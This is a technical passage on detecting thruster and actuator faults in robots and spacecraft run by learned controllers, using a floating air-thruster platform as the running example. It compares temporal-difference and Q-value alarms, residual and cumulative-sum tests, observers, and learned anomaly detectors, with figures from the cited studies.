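$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. If the critic is accurate and the machine behaves as it did in training, the error averages zero. It becomes negative when the reward or the next state is worse than expected.

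The misfire lowers the platform's reward by an average of 0.011 points per step. One pulse fails every ten seconds, or 50 steps, on average, so each failure reduces future reward by about 0.55 points, or slightly less after discounting. One step (0.2 seconds) after a failed pulse, the platform is only about 0.2 cm from where it should be, and the immediate reward has changed by about 0.002 points. A perfect critic trained on healthy thrusters would include the whole future loss in its value estimate at once, so the temporal-difference error would be over 200 times larger than the change in immediate reward.

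A real critic might not be accurate enough to reveal the failed pulse. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1.17 per step, the value of holding position is about 117 points. The failed pulse changes this by less than half a percent, which could easily be smaller than the critic's errors. Faults that cause much larger losses, such as a dead thruster that lets the platform drift away, should be easy to see.

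*DeepADMR* (Yahja, Kaviani and colleagues, 2023) describes an alarm of this kind for a policy that routes messages through a network of moving radios. The method keeps the critic after training and records its temporal-difference errors under normal conditions. In operation, it measures how far each new error lies from the recorded ones. Outliers add to a running total that triggers the alarm, so a single outlier isn't enough. Because the method compares new errors with recorded ones, it can work with a biased critic as long as the bias stays the same.

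They trained the policy on networks of 12 radios without interference, then tested it with a jammer and on networks of 50 radios. The jammer stopped acknowledgements from reaching the sender and caused a persistent shift in the errors. This was a favourable test because the reward depends directly on acknowledgements, whereas the platform's reward does not depend directly on its thrusters.

A critic trained with frequent misfires will account for them in its value estimates, so a misfire will produce smaller errors. The critic in the thruster study by Castan and Olivarez-Mendez has another problem, because it needs the true condition of every thruster as an input. An engineer could set that input to healthy for every thruster and look for errors, but that would be an untested use of the critic.

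### Measuring progress instead of reward

*To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) trains a value function on human demonstrations to estimate how many steps remain in a task, which avoids having to measure a complicated reward. If the estimate is 40 steps now, it should be 30 after ten more steps. If it is 38 instead, the robot is eight steps behind, so the robot backs away and tries something else.

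Comparing estimates several steps apart also helps in unfamiliar situations. A value network returns a number for any input, however little that input resembles its training data. After a robot loses its grip in an unfamiliar way, the latest estimate may be meaningless, but the estimate from before the mistake probably came from a familiar state. Du and colleagues found that such mistakes caused large, easily detected inconsistencies between the two estimates. This suggests that a bad estimate can still trigger an alarm, although some bad estimates may be consistent with earlier ones and go unnoticed.

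The method raised average success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on real robots. These gains come from the alarm and the retries together, so they don't measure the alarm's accuracy alone. On the platform, a progress monitor would detect a thruster fault that delays arrival. It would miss the misfire once the platform was within 5 cm of its mark, because the task would then count as finished.

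### Predicting safety violations from Q-values

Some policies calculate a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A policy trained by Q-learning usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses Q-values to predict safety violations. It first groups similar states by dividing every Q-value by a fixed number and rounding up. With a divisor of 5, a state with Q-values (42, 47) and a state with Q-values (43, 49) both become (9, 10). In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, this reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.

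The monitor keeps a list of the groups visited so far in the episode. A random forest, a classifier that averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses this list to estimate the probability of a violation. It is trained on earlier episodes labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks.

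| Task | Safety violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | The cart moves too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | The car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway Driving | The car hits another vehicle | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The first two results are excellent, but in Highway Driving the monitor missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 50% removed all the false alarms in Cart-Pole but delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57.

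All three tasks suit a monitor based on Q-values, because a violation either carries a penalty or ends an episode that would have earned more reward. The spacecraft inspection policies described earlier were trained with a reward that had no term for speed, so their Q-values would not directly reflect an approaching breach of the speed limit.

The tests also used the same working simulators that produced the training episodes. A broken actuator could lead to combinations of Q-values that the classifier has never encountered. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest either stopping the system or ignoring such combinations, and they ignored them in their tests because they were rare. But with a hardware fault, an unfamiliar combination might be the best warning available. *SMARLA* also requires a Q-value for each of a limited set of actions. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez use PPO, whose critic estimates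 only the value of the state, so *SMARLA* would need an extra network to work on their policy.

### When the reward is unavailable

The weighted test and the temporal-difference error both require a reward during operation, so Yahja and colleagues had to change theirs. The original version rewarded every radio along a successful route, but a radio cannot detect by itself whether a message reached its destination. The new version rewards a radio only if it receives an acknowledgement, which the radio can detect itself.

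Another option is to train a network to estimate the missing reward. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot that received rewards in only one half of a room. When both halves contained the same kinds of plants, the estimates were equally accurate in each. They then added cacti to the half without rewards, with a hidden penalty of one point for watering a cactus. The network failed to predict the penalty, and the robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

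The same could happen with a hardware fault. A reward network trained only on healthy operation may predict a normal reward when the true reward is low, so the alarm would not go off. Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced the problem by training 500 reward networks and planning for the more pessimistic predictions, which cut the watering of some unfamiliar plants by about 80%. A monitor could treat differences between the networks' predictions as a warning, although networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

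### Which faults would these monitors catch?

The table below applies this reasoning to the platform, assuming that cameras provide the position used in the reward and that the critic was trained on healthy thrusters. The entries are expectations, not test results.

| Change | Weighted reward test | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|
| A thruster dies and no other can replace it | Alarm, probably within an episode | Alarm as the platform starts to drift |
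| Half the pulses fail and the platform holds at 2 cm | Alarm after several episodes | Small drop at each failed pulse |
| A thruster loses half its force, but the policy removes the offset | No alarm after the policy adjusts | No alarm after the policy adjusts |
| The camera calibration slips by 3 cm | No lasting change | One jump if the slip is sudden |
| The floor tilts and the platform holds at 2 cm | Alarm, although the thrusters are healthy | Very small drop at every step |

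The third row shows the most serious gap. A critic learns to predict the reward, so it misses the faults that the reward misses. If the policy fully compensates for a fault and the motion returns to normal, neither the reward nor the critic's estimate would be expected to change.

Newer work provides better ways to test such monitors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) simulates an actuator that gets stuck while the policy keeps issuing commands, and records the commanded and executed actions separately. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against judging a detector by comparing its scores before and after a fault in the same episode. The errors of learned models often rise late in healthy episodes too, so a detector can appear to detect a fault that had no effect. Temporal-difference errors could rise in the same way,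 so a fair test would compare them with errors from the same stage of a healthy episode.

In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), checks on the learning curves, which summarize the reward during training, missed many software faults in the data passing between the simulator and the training program. Comparing the two programs' records step by step found the fault in all 585 faulty runs on three simulated tasks, with no false alarms in 81 healthy runs.

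## How can a monitor tell that an actuator did not do what it was commanded to do?

A working thruster pulse changes the floating platform's speed by 1 cm/s. When a pulse fails, the reward barely changes, but the platform is immediately moving at the wrong speed. A monitor that receives both the commands and the camera measurements can check for the 1 cm/s change after every pulse.

This check comes from classical fault detection. It depends only on the command, not on how the controller chose it, so it applies to a learned policy without modification. It also detects a weak thruster when the policy fully compensates for it, a fault that neither the reward nor the critic reveals. The platform returns to its mark, but each pulse still changes its speed by less than it should.

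### Testing a single pulse

The monitor takes the platform's present velocity and the commanded action, and predicts the velocity one step later. It then subtracts the measured velocity. The difference is the residual, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the measurement noise, $\sigma$, gives a score:

$$z = \frac{\Delta v_{\text{predicted}} - \Delta v_{\text{measured}}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the noise in a measured velocity change is 0.004 m/s. When the pulse works, $z$ averages zero. When the pulse is missing, the velocity change is 0.01 m/s smaller than expected, so $z$ averages 0.01/0.004 = 2.5.

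A single score of that size is weak evidence, because an alarm set at 2.5 would miss half of the failed pulses and would go off falsely on a healthy thruster about once every 160 pulses, or every 27 minutes.

Even so, the score already separates the misfire from the tilted floor, although both leave the platform at the same 2 cm offset. The tilt adds a push of 0.01 N, which changes the speed by 0.0002 m/s, a twentieth of a standard deviation, in each 0.2-second step, whether or not the thruster fires. The misfire produces a shift 50 times larger, and only in steps with a commanded pulse.

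### Adding up evidence from several pulses

The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, combines the scores. After each commanded pulse, the monitor updates a running total:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + z - k).$$

It raises an alarm when the total $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$, here 5. Subtracting $k$ keeps the total near zero while the thruster is healthy. Usually $k$ is half the shift that the fault would cause, which is 1.25 for a dead thruster. The total then rises by an average of 1.25 per failed pulse and reaches 5 after about four pulses.

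*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) recommends choosing $k$ first, so that the total stays bounded without a fault, and then choosing $h$ to give the desired false-alarm rate. A formula by David Siegmund gives the average number of samples before an alarm. In the form used by Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, it is

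$$N \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average of $z$ minus $k$. If $\Delta$ is zero, $N$ is about $b^2$. For a dead thruster, $\Delta$ is 1.25 and the formula gives 4.6 pulses. For a healthy thruster, $\Delta$ is −1.25 and it gives 1.58 million pulses between false alarms. At one pulse every ten seconds, that is about six months.

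The misfire is harder to detect. When half the pulses fail, $z$ averages 1.25, and subtracting $k = 1.25$ cancels this, so the total has no upward trend and crosses the threshold only by chance. Lowering $k$ to 0.625 restores the trend, and the total reaches 5 after about eight commanded pulses. The policy commands a pulse every five seconds by then, so detection takes about 40 seconds. Averaging the reward over whole episodes took more than five hours to detect the misfire.

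The lower $k$ also causes a false alarm every 2,840 pulses, or roughly every eight hours. Raising $h$ to 10 fixes this but slows detection, as the table shows.

| Setting | Pulses between false alarms | Pulses to detect a dead thruster | Half the pulses fail at random | Every pulse has half its force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1.25$, $h = 5$ | 1.6 million | 4.6 | about 18 | 38 |
| $k = 0.625$, $h = 5$ | 2,800 | 3.1 | about 8 | 9 |
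| $k = 0.625$, $h = 10$ | 1.5 million | 5.8 | about 16 | 17 |

The formula assumes that $z$ has a standard deviation of 1. Random misfires raise it to 1.6, because $z$ is near zero after some pulses and near 2.5 after others. The fourth column therefore includes a rough correction for the extra scatter. At similar false-alarm rates, the lower $k$ more than halves the delay for a thruster that always delivers half its force, but hardly shortens it for random misfires.

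These false-alarm figures assume normally distributed noise. With $k = 1.25$, a single velocity error of 2.5 cm/s is enough to push the total from zero past the threshold. Normally distributed noise should almost never produce such an error, but a camera that briefly confuses two markers easily could. Estimating the actual false-alarm rate therefore requires recordings from the real machine.

The monitor must also leave out steps without a commanded pulse. There are 24 such steps between two pulses five seconds apart, and each would lower the total by 1.25 on average, so the evidence from one failed pulse would be gone before the next.

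### Observers

A one-step prediction needs a good measurement of the present state. When sensors are noisy or leave out part of the state, engineers usually use an observer, which is a simulation of the machine that runs alongside it. The simulation receives the same commands as the machine, and the measurements continually correct it. In its standard linear form,

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t - Lr_t, \qquad r_t = C\hat{x}_t - y_t.$$

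Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated state, $u_t$ the commanded action and $y_t$ the measurement. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without a command, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ which parts of the state the sensors measure. The gain $L$ determines how strongly the residual $r_t$ corrects the estimate.

For the platform's velocity in one direction, the residual follows a simple rule. Let $b$ be the velocity change produced by one unit of thrust over a step, with $s$ and $\delta$ again standing for remaining effectiveness and uncommanded thrust. Without noise,

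$$r_{t+1} = (1 - L)\,r_t + b(1 - s)u_t - b\delta.$$

If the thruster is healthy, the residual decays. A weak thruster adds to it with every command, and a valve stuck open changes it at every step.

With a gain of $L = 1$, each missing pulse affects the residual for only one step. A small gain keeps the effect in the residual for longer, but it also lets the effects of small model errors accumulate. If the model leaves out the steady 0.01 N push, a gain of 0.02 lets the residual build up to 0.01 m/s, which is as large as the effect of a missing pulse.

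An observer can also estimate the unexplained force directly. *Fault Diagnosis for Underwater Vehicles using Moving Horizon Estimation and Gaussian Processes* (Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) applies this method to a seven-thruster underwater vehicle in a laboratory tank. Every 40 milliseconds, the observer searches for the smallest unexplained forces that reconcile the last 0.6 seconds of commands with the measured motion. It then subtracts the unexplained force expected from a healthy vehicle moving in the same way. The remainder should be zero unless a thruster has failed.

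### Finding the failed thruster

Each thruster pushes in a particular direction from a particular place, so losing one leaves a recognisable pattern across the axes of motion. In the observer, that pattern is the thruster's column of the matrix $B$.

Suppose the platform is a disc with a radius of 20 cm. Its left and right edges each have one thruster that pushes forward and one that pushes backward. A pulse from the left forward thruster adds 1 cm/s of forward speed and turns the platform clockwise at 0.1 radians per second. For each of several faults, the table compares the measured motion with the prediction.

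| Fault | Forward speed | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left forward pulse missing | 1 cm/s too low | 0.1 rad/s too far anticlockwise |
| Right forward pulse missing | 1 cm/s too low | 0.1 rad/s too far clockwise |
| Both forward pulses missing | 2 cm/s too low | As predicted |
| Left backward thruster fires without a command | 1 cm/s too low | 0.1 rad/s too far anticlockwise |

The first and last rows are identical because losing a forward push has the same effect as gaining a backward one. A monitor can tell the two faults apart by their timing, since a missing forward pulse affects the motion only when the policy commands the forward thruster, while a backward thruster stuck open affects it all the time.

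Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos turn this comparison into a statistical test. For each thruster $j$, the expected residual is $-(1 - s_j)\,b_j u_j$, where $b_j$ is the thruster's column of $B$ and $u_j$ its command. Their software finds the value of $s_j$ that best fits the past three seconds, and scores how much better it fits than assuming no fault. If several thrusters exceed the alarm threshold, the software picks the one with the highest score.

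In the first experiment, Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos disabled one thruster while an operator drove the vehicle by joystick. The test raised an alarm about two seconds later and identified the correct thruster. The scores of healthy thrusters rose too, because the four horizontal thrusters have similar columns. The test also identified the faulty thruster in a second joystick experiment and in three experiments under automatic control, with the thruster at 0%, 25% and 50% of its normal force. They assume that only one thruster fails at a time. Five experiments are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the automatic controller was conventional.

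The test estimates the damage as well as raising an alarm. On the platform, the noise is 0.4 times the size of the pulse, so one pulse gives an estimate of $s$ with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging over 16 pulses reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 for a steadily weak thruster. For the misfiring one, it is 0.16 because the number of pulses that fail also varies.

Other designs run several residual tests at once. In *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016), each residual is insensitive to one chosen actuator. If every residual rises except the one insensitive to actuator 3, actuator 3 is probably faulty. Henry, Bornschlegl and colleagues (2013) instead used correlation to identify the faulty thruster, in a design for the orbiter of a Mars sample-return mission. In a detailed simulation, their method detected and identified thruster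 faults in less than 1.1 seconds.

A monitor can identify faults much more reliably if it chooses from a fixed list. *Gyro-based maximum-likelihood thruster fault detection and identification* (Wilson, Lages and Mah, 2002) describes a monitor for the X-38, a NASA test vehicle for a space-station lifeboat. Wilson, Lages and Mah first tried to estimate the strength of all 16 thrusters continuously, but this was unreliable, partly because the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, were noisy and partly because some thrusters fired too rarely. Their final version compares the unexplained rotation with a list of 40 faults, each a thruster or pair of thrusters stuck on or off. In simulation, it usually detected a fault within half a second of firing and identified the correct one in 99.98% of test cases.

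The example platform's misfire would not fit such a catalogue, because the thruster is neither stuck on nor stuck off. The X-38 monitor rules out a fault if later measurements contradict it, so it would probably detect a problem during a run of failed pulses, then rule out the faulty thruster as soon as a pulse worked.

### When the prediction is wrong

A residual measures the disagreement between the model and the machine, so it can also come from an error in the model. On the real platform used by El-Hariry and colleagues, the thrusters share one pressure line, so each produces less force when two are open. A monitor whose model predicts the full 1 N from each would report that both had lost half their effectiveness.

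Sharing the air line can also hide a real fault. Suppose the policy opens both forward thrusters and one nozzle is blocked. The other may then receive all the air and deliver 1 N. The total forward force would be correct, so the monitor could detect the blockage only from the rotation.

Delays cause a similar problem. Twenty milliseconds after a new command, the drone motors in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* have made only about 12% of the requested change in speed. A monitor that assumes an immediate response would compute a large residual after every sharp command, and a learned policy may issue many such commands.

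Panetsos and Kyriakopoulos measured how much a model error matters by repeating one analysis without their correction for forces that the model does not explain in a healthy vehicle. The scores of several thrusters crossed the threshold before any fault had begun. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the false scores were about as high as those from real faults. The estimate of the remaining thrust was also wrong.

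The correction requires data and computing power. It was fitted to more than 100,000 measurements from fault-free driving, which is over an hour at 25 measurements a second. It ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, connected to the vehicle by cable. The tank had no significant currents, so a correction fitted there might fail in the sea.

Even with the correction, they set the alarm threshold at 150. If the noise matched the test's assumptions exactly, this would correspond to about 12 standard deviations, far more than a false-alarm target would normally require. Much of the gap is probably because the test assumes independent samples, while successive force estimates use overlapping data. This is a good reason to set thresholds from recorded normal operation, as they did.

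Engineers can remove a disturbance from the residual altogether if they know its direction. *Algebraic Fault Detection and Identification for Rigid Robots* (2019) does this by multiplying the residual by a matrix that cancels the disturbance. On the platform, this would prevent a tilted floor from causing an alarm. But the misfiring thruster acts along the same line as the tilt, so this would also remove most of the evidence of the misfire. The misfire would still produce a residual only if the thruster were mounted off-centre, because it would then affect the platform's rotation.

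### Departures from a planned path

Some monitors compare the machine's position with a planned path instead of checking each command. *Tracking Error Based Fault Tolerant Scheme for Marine Vehicles with Thruster Redundancy* (2025) combines the errors in position and heading into one number and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises at sharp corners in the path, where even a healthy vessel falls behind.

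In *Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space*, Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a neural network that guides a spacecraft. The network learned by imitating a conventional planner, not by reinforcement learning, but once deployed it plays the same role as a policy. In simulation, the spacecraft starts 100 metres from a satellite and has two hours to reach a point 5 metres from it.

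Their alarm has a theoretical justification. Suppose the network's commands differ from the planner's by at most $\varepsilon$, and disturbances change the commands by at most $\bar d$. If nearby trajectories converge at rate $\alpha$, the distance between the actual and planned paths eventually stays below a limit of the form

$$\text{constant} \times \frac{\varepsilon + \bar d}{\alpha}.$$

A larger departure means that one of the assumptions has failed, and a weak thruster is a likely reason.

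In the simulations, however, Kumar and colleagues set the alarm limit at 0.25 metres by experiment, not with this formula. They also replaced the planner's path, which would not be available in space, with one predicted by running the network in a fault-free simulation. The theory supports using a limit, but it does not guarantee the 0.25-metre limit.

After an alarm, the software uses regression on recent commands and the measured motion to estimate the remaining effectiveness along each of three axes. It then adjusts the network's output. The table gives the average distance from the intended final position over 100 trials.

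| Condition | Final error |
|---|---|
| No fault | 1.33 m |
| 20 to 40% of thrust lost on each axis from the start, no adjustment | 24.79 m |
| Same loss, with adjustment | 3.05 m |
| Loss begins after 1,000 seconds, alarm triggers adjustment | 4.29 m |

The last result suggests that the alarm came early enough to be useful, since most of the two hours remained. Kumar and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or an average detection delay. The regression assigns the loss to an axis, so it would not identify which of several thrusters on that axis had failed.

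A path-based alarm suits this spacecraft because the fault moves it far off course. It would work poorly on the platform, where the misfire adds only 1 cm to the average offset. Feedback reduces the deviation from the path, just as it protects the reward. The fault still shows in the commands, which is why Kumar and colleagues need them to estimate the damage.

### Inferring joint faults from recent observations

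A legged robot is harder to model than a platform or spacecraft because its feet repeatedly hit and leave the ground. A weak knee and a soft patch of soil can have similar effects on a single step. Researchers therefore often train a network to recognise faults from a short history of observations.

*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to detect leg failures in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Its inputs include joint positions and velocities, the body's rotation and acceleration, and the requested speed. It outputs a probability for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. The classifier is trained in simulation, where the robot's actual condition is always known. Its output selects one of four specialised sets of network layers, called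 experts, to control the robot.

Training used more than 16,000 simulated robots at a time, roughly 4,000 for each condition. The evaluation compared the system's rewards with those of a single general-purpose policy across 8,192 robots. The two performed about equally well with every leg working. The system earned more reward with one failed leg, and its advantage was greatest with two. A small version, with 32 units in each of three layers, performed about as well as a general-purpose policy with 128 units per layer.

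Turrisi and colleagues disabled both hind legs on the real robot and drove it back to its starting point on flat ground using its front legs. They then restored the legs, disabled only the left hind one and drove the robot over rocks. These tests show that the whole system can work on hardware. But they do not report how often the classifier was right or how quickly it responded, so its value as an alarm is unknown.

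The classifier's probabilities must also add up to one across the four conditions, and any other fault has no category of its own. For example, a joint that works intermittently might make the output switch between "no fault" and "failed leg". Turrisi and colleagues omitted the right front leg because they expect its behavior to mirror the left's, but a deployed classifier would need a category for it or a way to mirror the inputs.

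A policy can also infer faults without outputting an explicit diagnosis. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for a 68 kg four-legged robot. During training, the critic receives the condition of every joint and compresses it, with other information, into a short list of numbers. The policy learns to reproduce that list from its recent observations. These include the gap between each joint's commanded and measured angles, which is very close to a residual.

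This helps the robot walk with a dead motor, but nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers in the list, so an operator could not use them as an alarm in their current form.

### Faults that the motion does not reveal

A monitor cannot detect that a thruster can no longer fire until the controller commands it to. In one of the X-38 simulations by Wilson and colleagues, a thruster failed three seconds into the run, but the controller did not use it for the next 23 seconds. Once the controller commanded it again, detection took 0.6 seconds of commanded firing. A learned policy that has stopped using a weak thruster therefore also stops producing evidence about it. This matters most for thrusters reserved for emergencies.

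Simultaneous faults can cancel out or look like a different fault. If a policy fires two opposing thrusters together and both lose half their force, the platform still moves as predicted. *MCE-based Direct FTC Method for Dynamic Positioning of Underwater Vehicles* (2025) points out that on vessels with redundant thrusters, three simultaneous faults can be impossible to distinguish from a fault in the one remaining thruster. A monitor would normally report the single fault because it is more probable, and would occasionally be wrong.

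A change in mass can look like a fault in every thruster. If someone adds a 1 kg instrument to the 10 kg platform, each pulse changes the platform's speed by 0.91 cm/s instead of 1 cm/s, as if all the thrusters had lost 9% of their force. Wilson, Sutter and colleagues (*Motion-Based System Identification and Fault Detection and Isolation Technologies*, 2003) developed software that estimates a spacecraft's mass properties during flight, partly to prevent this confusion. They tested it on a small free-flying satellite aboard an aircraft that briefly produces weightlessness.

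Very small faults are hard to detect in a single pulse because of noise. A 5% loss of thrust shifts the platform's score by only 0.125 standard deviations per pulse. Averaging about 1,000 pulses would reveal the loss at four standard deviations, but at one pulse every ten seconds this would take nearly three hours. Averaging also works only if the model is accurate. In the X-38 simulations, a healthy thruster's true strength could differ from its nominal value by up to about 5%. Averaging cannot distinguish a 5% fault from a 5% error in the model, so engineers would first have to measure each thruster's normal strength.

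Firing a thruster can also disturb the sensors that measure its effect. In the weightless tests, opening or closing a thruster made the gyroscopes ring at 338 cycles per second. Wilson and colleagues had to filter out the ringing, and they used long pulses of 0.8 seconds with short pauses to limit it.

### Test commands

If a thruster has been idle for too long, the monitor can command it to fire, then measure the response. The simplest test on the platform is a 0.1-second pulse followed one step later by a pulse from the opposing thruster. The first pulse moves the platform at 1 cm/s, and the second stops it after about 2 mm. This tests both thrusters and hardly affects the task.

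Gas consumption is a more serious drawback. Detecting a dead thruster takes about five pulses, so testing eight thrusters takes about 40. The healthy platform uses 360 pulses an hour to hold its position, so an hourly test would add about 11%. Each test also wears the valves, and a valve that opens for a test might fail to close.

Smaller pulses use more gas overall. Halving a pulse halves the shift in $z$, so the monitor needs four times as many pulses for equally strong evidence, which doubles the total gas used. Larger pulses disturb the platform more, however, so it makes sense to run the test while the platform is waiting rather than docking.

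The monitor also has to include the test pulse in its prediction. If the policy receives its own previous action as an input, like the one trained by Gravina and colleagues, the pulse has to be added to that input too, or the input will not match what the robot was told to do.

Sometimes a monitor can test thrusters during a burn the vehicle needs anyway, by changing which ones fire. During the X-38's long deorbit burn, six of its eight main thrusters fire together. Some faults among these thrusters produce almost the same rotation, so the monitor switches to a different symmetrical set of six and checks whether the rotation changes. The switch can extend identification to nearly five seconds, but by the end the vehicle is already using a set in which the fault does no harm.

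### Measuring the actuator directly

A pressure sensor in a thruster's nozzle can detect a missing pulse without a model of the vehicle's motion. A tilted floor or a change in mass does not affect it, and it identifies the failed thruster at once. Wilson, Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that fault detection systems often use such sensors, but favour motion-based detection for small spacecraft because it avoids the cost, mass and complexity that the sensors add.

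Cheaper measurements can miss important faults. The X-38 had only temperature sensors in its thrusters. Their readings rise about a second after firing begins but take minutes to fall, so they can miss a failed pulse if the thruster has just fired. The table shows what different measurements could be expected to contribute on a machine with thrusters or electric motors.

| Measurement | Detects well | May miss |
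|---|---|---|
| Nozzle pressure | Missing, weak or uncommanded pulses | A nozzle knocked out of alignment |
| Nozzle temperature | A hot-gas thruster that stays on or has been cold for a long time | A missing pulse soon after a working one |
| Valve current | A broken wire or a command that never arrived | A blocked nozzle or an empty tank |
| Motor current | A jammed or unloaded motor | A small loss of force from a damaged propeller |
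| Supply voltage | A weak battery that affects several motors | A fault in one motor |
| Motion residual | Any fault that changes the motion enough | An idle actuator or faults that cancel |

Motor currents are often available on legged robots at little extra cost. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) combined the currents of two hip motors with the position and velocity of the limb. They trained a network on recordings of an undamaged four-legged robot and used it to flag unusual readings. It flagged 99.9% of readings from a robot missing its left front limb and 96.9% from one missing its right front limb.

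It also flagged 16 to 18% of readings from the healthy robot. The sensors recorded 60 readings a second, so an alarm on each flagged reading would go off about ten times a second. Stewart-Height and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed damage and analysed the recordings afterwards, but a practical version would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm. They also did not test currents and motion separately, so it is unclear how much the currents contributed.

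On the platform, measuring valve current would complement the residual well. If a commanded pulse produces neither current nor motion, the fault is probably in the wiring or electronics. If the current is normal but there is no motion, an engineer should check the valve, the nozzle and the air supply. Current alone would not be enough, because a valve that sticks shut half the time could draw normal current on every pulse.

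## How well do learned anomaly detectors work on these controllers?

In published tests, learned anomaly detectors are very good at detecting faulty sensors but much less consistent at detecting faulty actuators. They are trained on recordings of the machine working properly, so they don't need examples of faults. This helps because nobody can record every way a machine might break. They are an alternative to residual tests, which require a prediction of what each command should do. That prediction is hard to calculate for a machine such as a legged robot.

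### What a detector learns from healthy runs

The most direct method is next-state prediction. Engineers train a network on healthy runs to predict the next state from the current state and the commanded action. In operation, the anomaly score is the network's prediction error, which is a residual from a learned model instead of a calculated one.

The learned model can predict most steps correctly and still score faults wrongly. While the healthy platform holds its position, it fires about once every 50 steps, so a network that ignores the command and always predicts a constant velocity would be right on 98% of those steps. But it would give each working pulse a high anomaly score and each failed pulse a low one. To prevent this, the training data must contain plenty of pulses, or the training must give them extra weight.

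An ensemble is a group of networks trained on different samples of the same recordings. Their predictions tend to agree where data were plentiful and to differ where data were scarce, so disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar conditions. For $M$ networks with predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}$ and average prediction $\bar{s}$, a common score is

$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)} - \bar{s} \right\rVert^2 .$$

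This formula doesn't include the measured next state. If a pulse fails while the platform is 2 cm from its mark, the networks may all predict that the platform will speed up by 1 cm/s, and the score stays low even though the platform doesn't speed up. Disagreement would rise only if the fault moved the platform into an unfamiliar state.

Other detectors score only the states, not the commands. Kernel density estimation, for example, gives a high score to states that rarely occurred in the healthy recordings. It would give a low score to an offset of 2 cm, because the platform passes through that offset on every approach. Detectors that calculate statistics over a window of time have a better chance of detecting the fault, since they can respond to the platform staying at that offset.

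### The area under the ROC curve

Most studies compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of faulty steps that a detector flags against the share of healthy steps it flags, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

Suppose three healthy steps score 1, 2 and 4, and three faulty steps score 3, 5 and 6. Pairing each healthy step with each faulty one gives nine pairs. The faulty step scores higher in eight of them, all except the pair of 3 and 4, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

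An AUC depends heavily on which steps count as faulty. The velocity score used for the platform separates failed pulses from working ones with an AUC of 0.96. But benchmarks usually count every step after the fault begins as faulty. The misfiring platform commands a pulse every 25 steps and half of them fail, so only one step in 50 contains a missing pulse, and the AUC over all steps drops to 0.51. A cumulative-sum alarm that uses the same scores, but only at commanded pulses, still detects the misfire in about 40 seconds. A poor AUC on an intermittent fault may therefore be due more to the labelling than to the detector.

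### The first benchmarks

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) trained a policy for each of seven simulated environments and recorded 10,000 normal runs of each. They also recorded 1,000 runs with each of eight types of anomaly, four in the sensors and four in the machine or its surroundings. Each anomaly began at a random time and was mild enough that the policy did not fail at once, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm after it is useless.

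In LunarLander, a policy fires a main engine and two side engines to land a craft. The table shows the policy's average return over 1,000 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Average return |
|---|---|
| Normal | 213.5 |
| Noisy sensors | 185.8 |
| Miscalibrated sensors | 148.3 |
| Slowly drifting sensors | 129.3 |
| Dead sensors | 124.4 |
| Wind from either side | about 117 |
| Altered gravity | 100.5 |
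| Altered engine power | 81.0 |

The wind in this test is closer to an actuator fault than its name suggests. The simulator produces it by cancelling half the commands to one side engine, which is the same fault as the example platform's misfire, and strengthening the other side engine.

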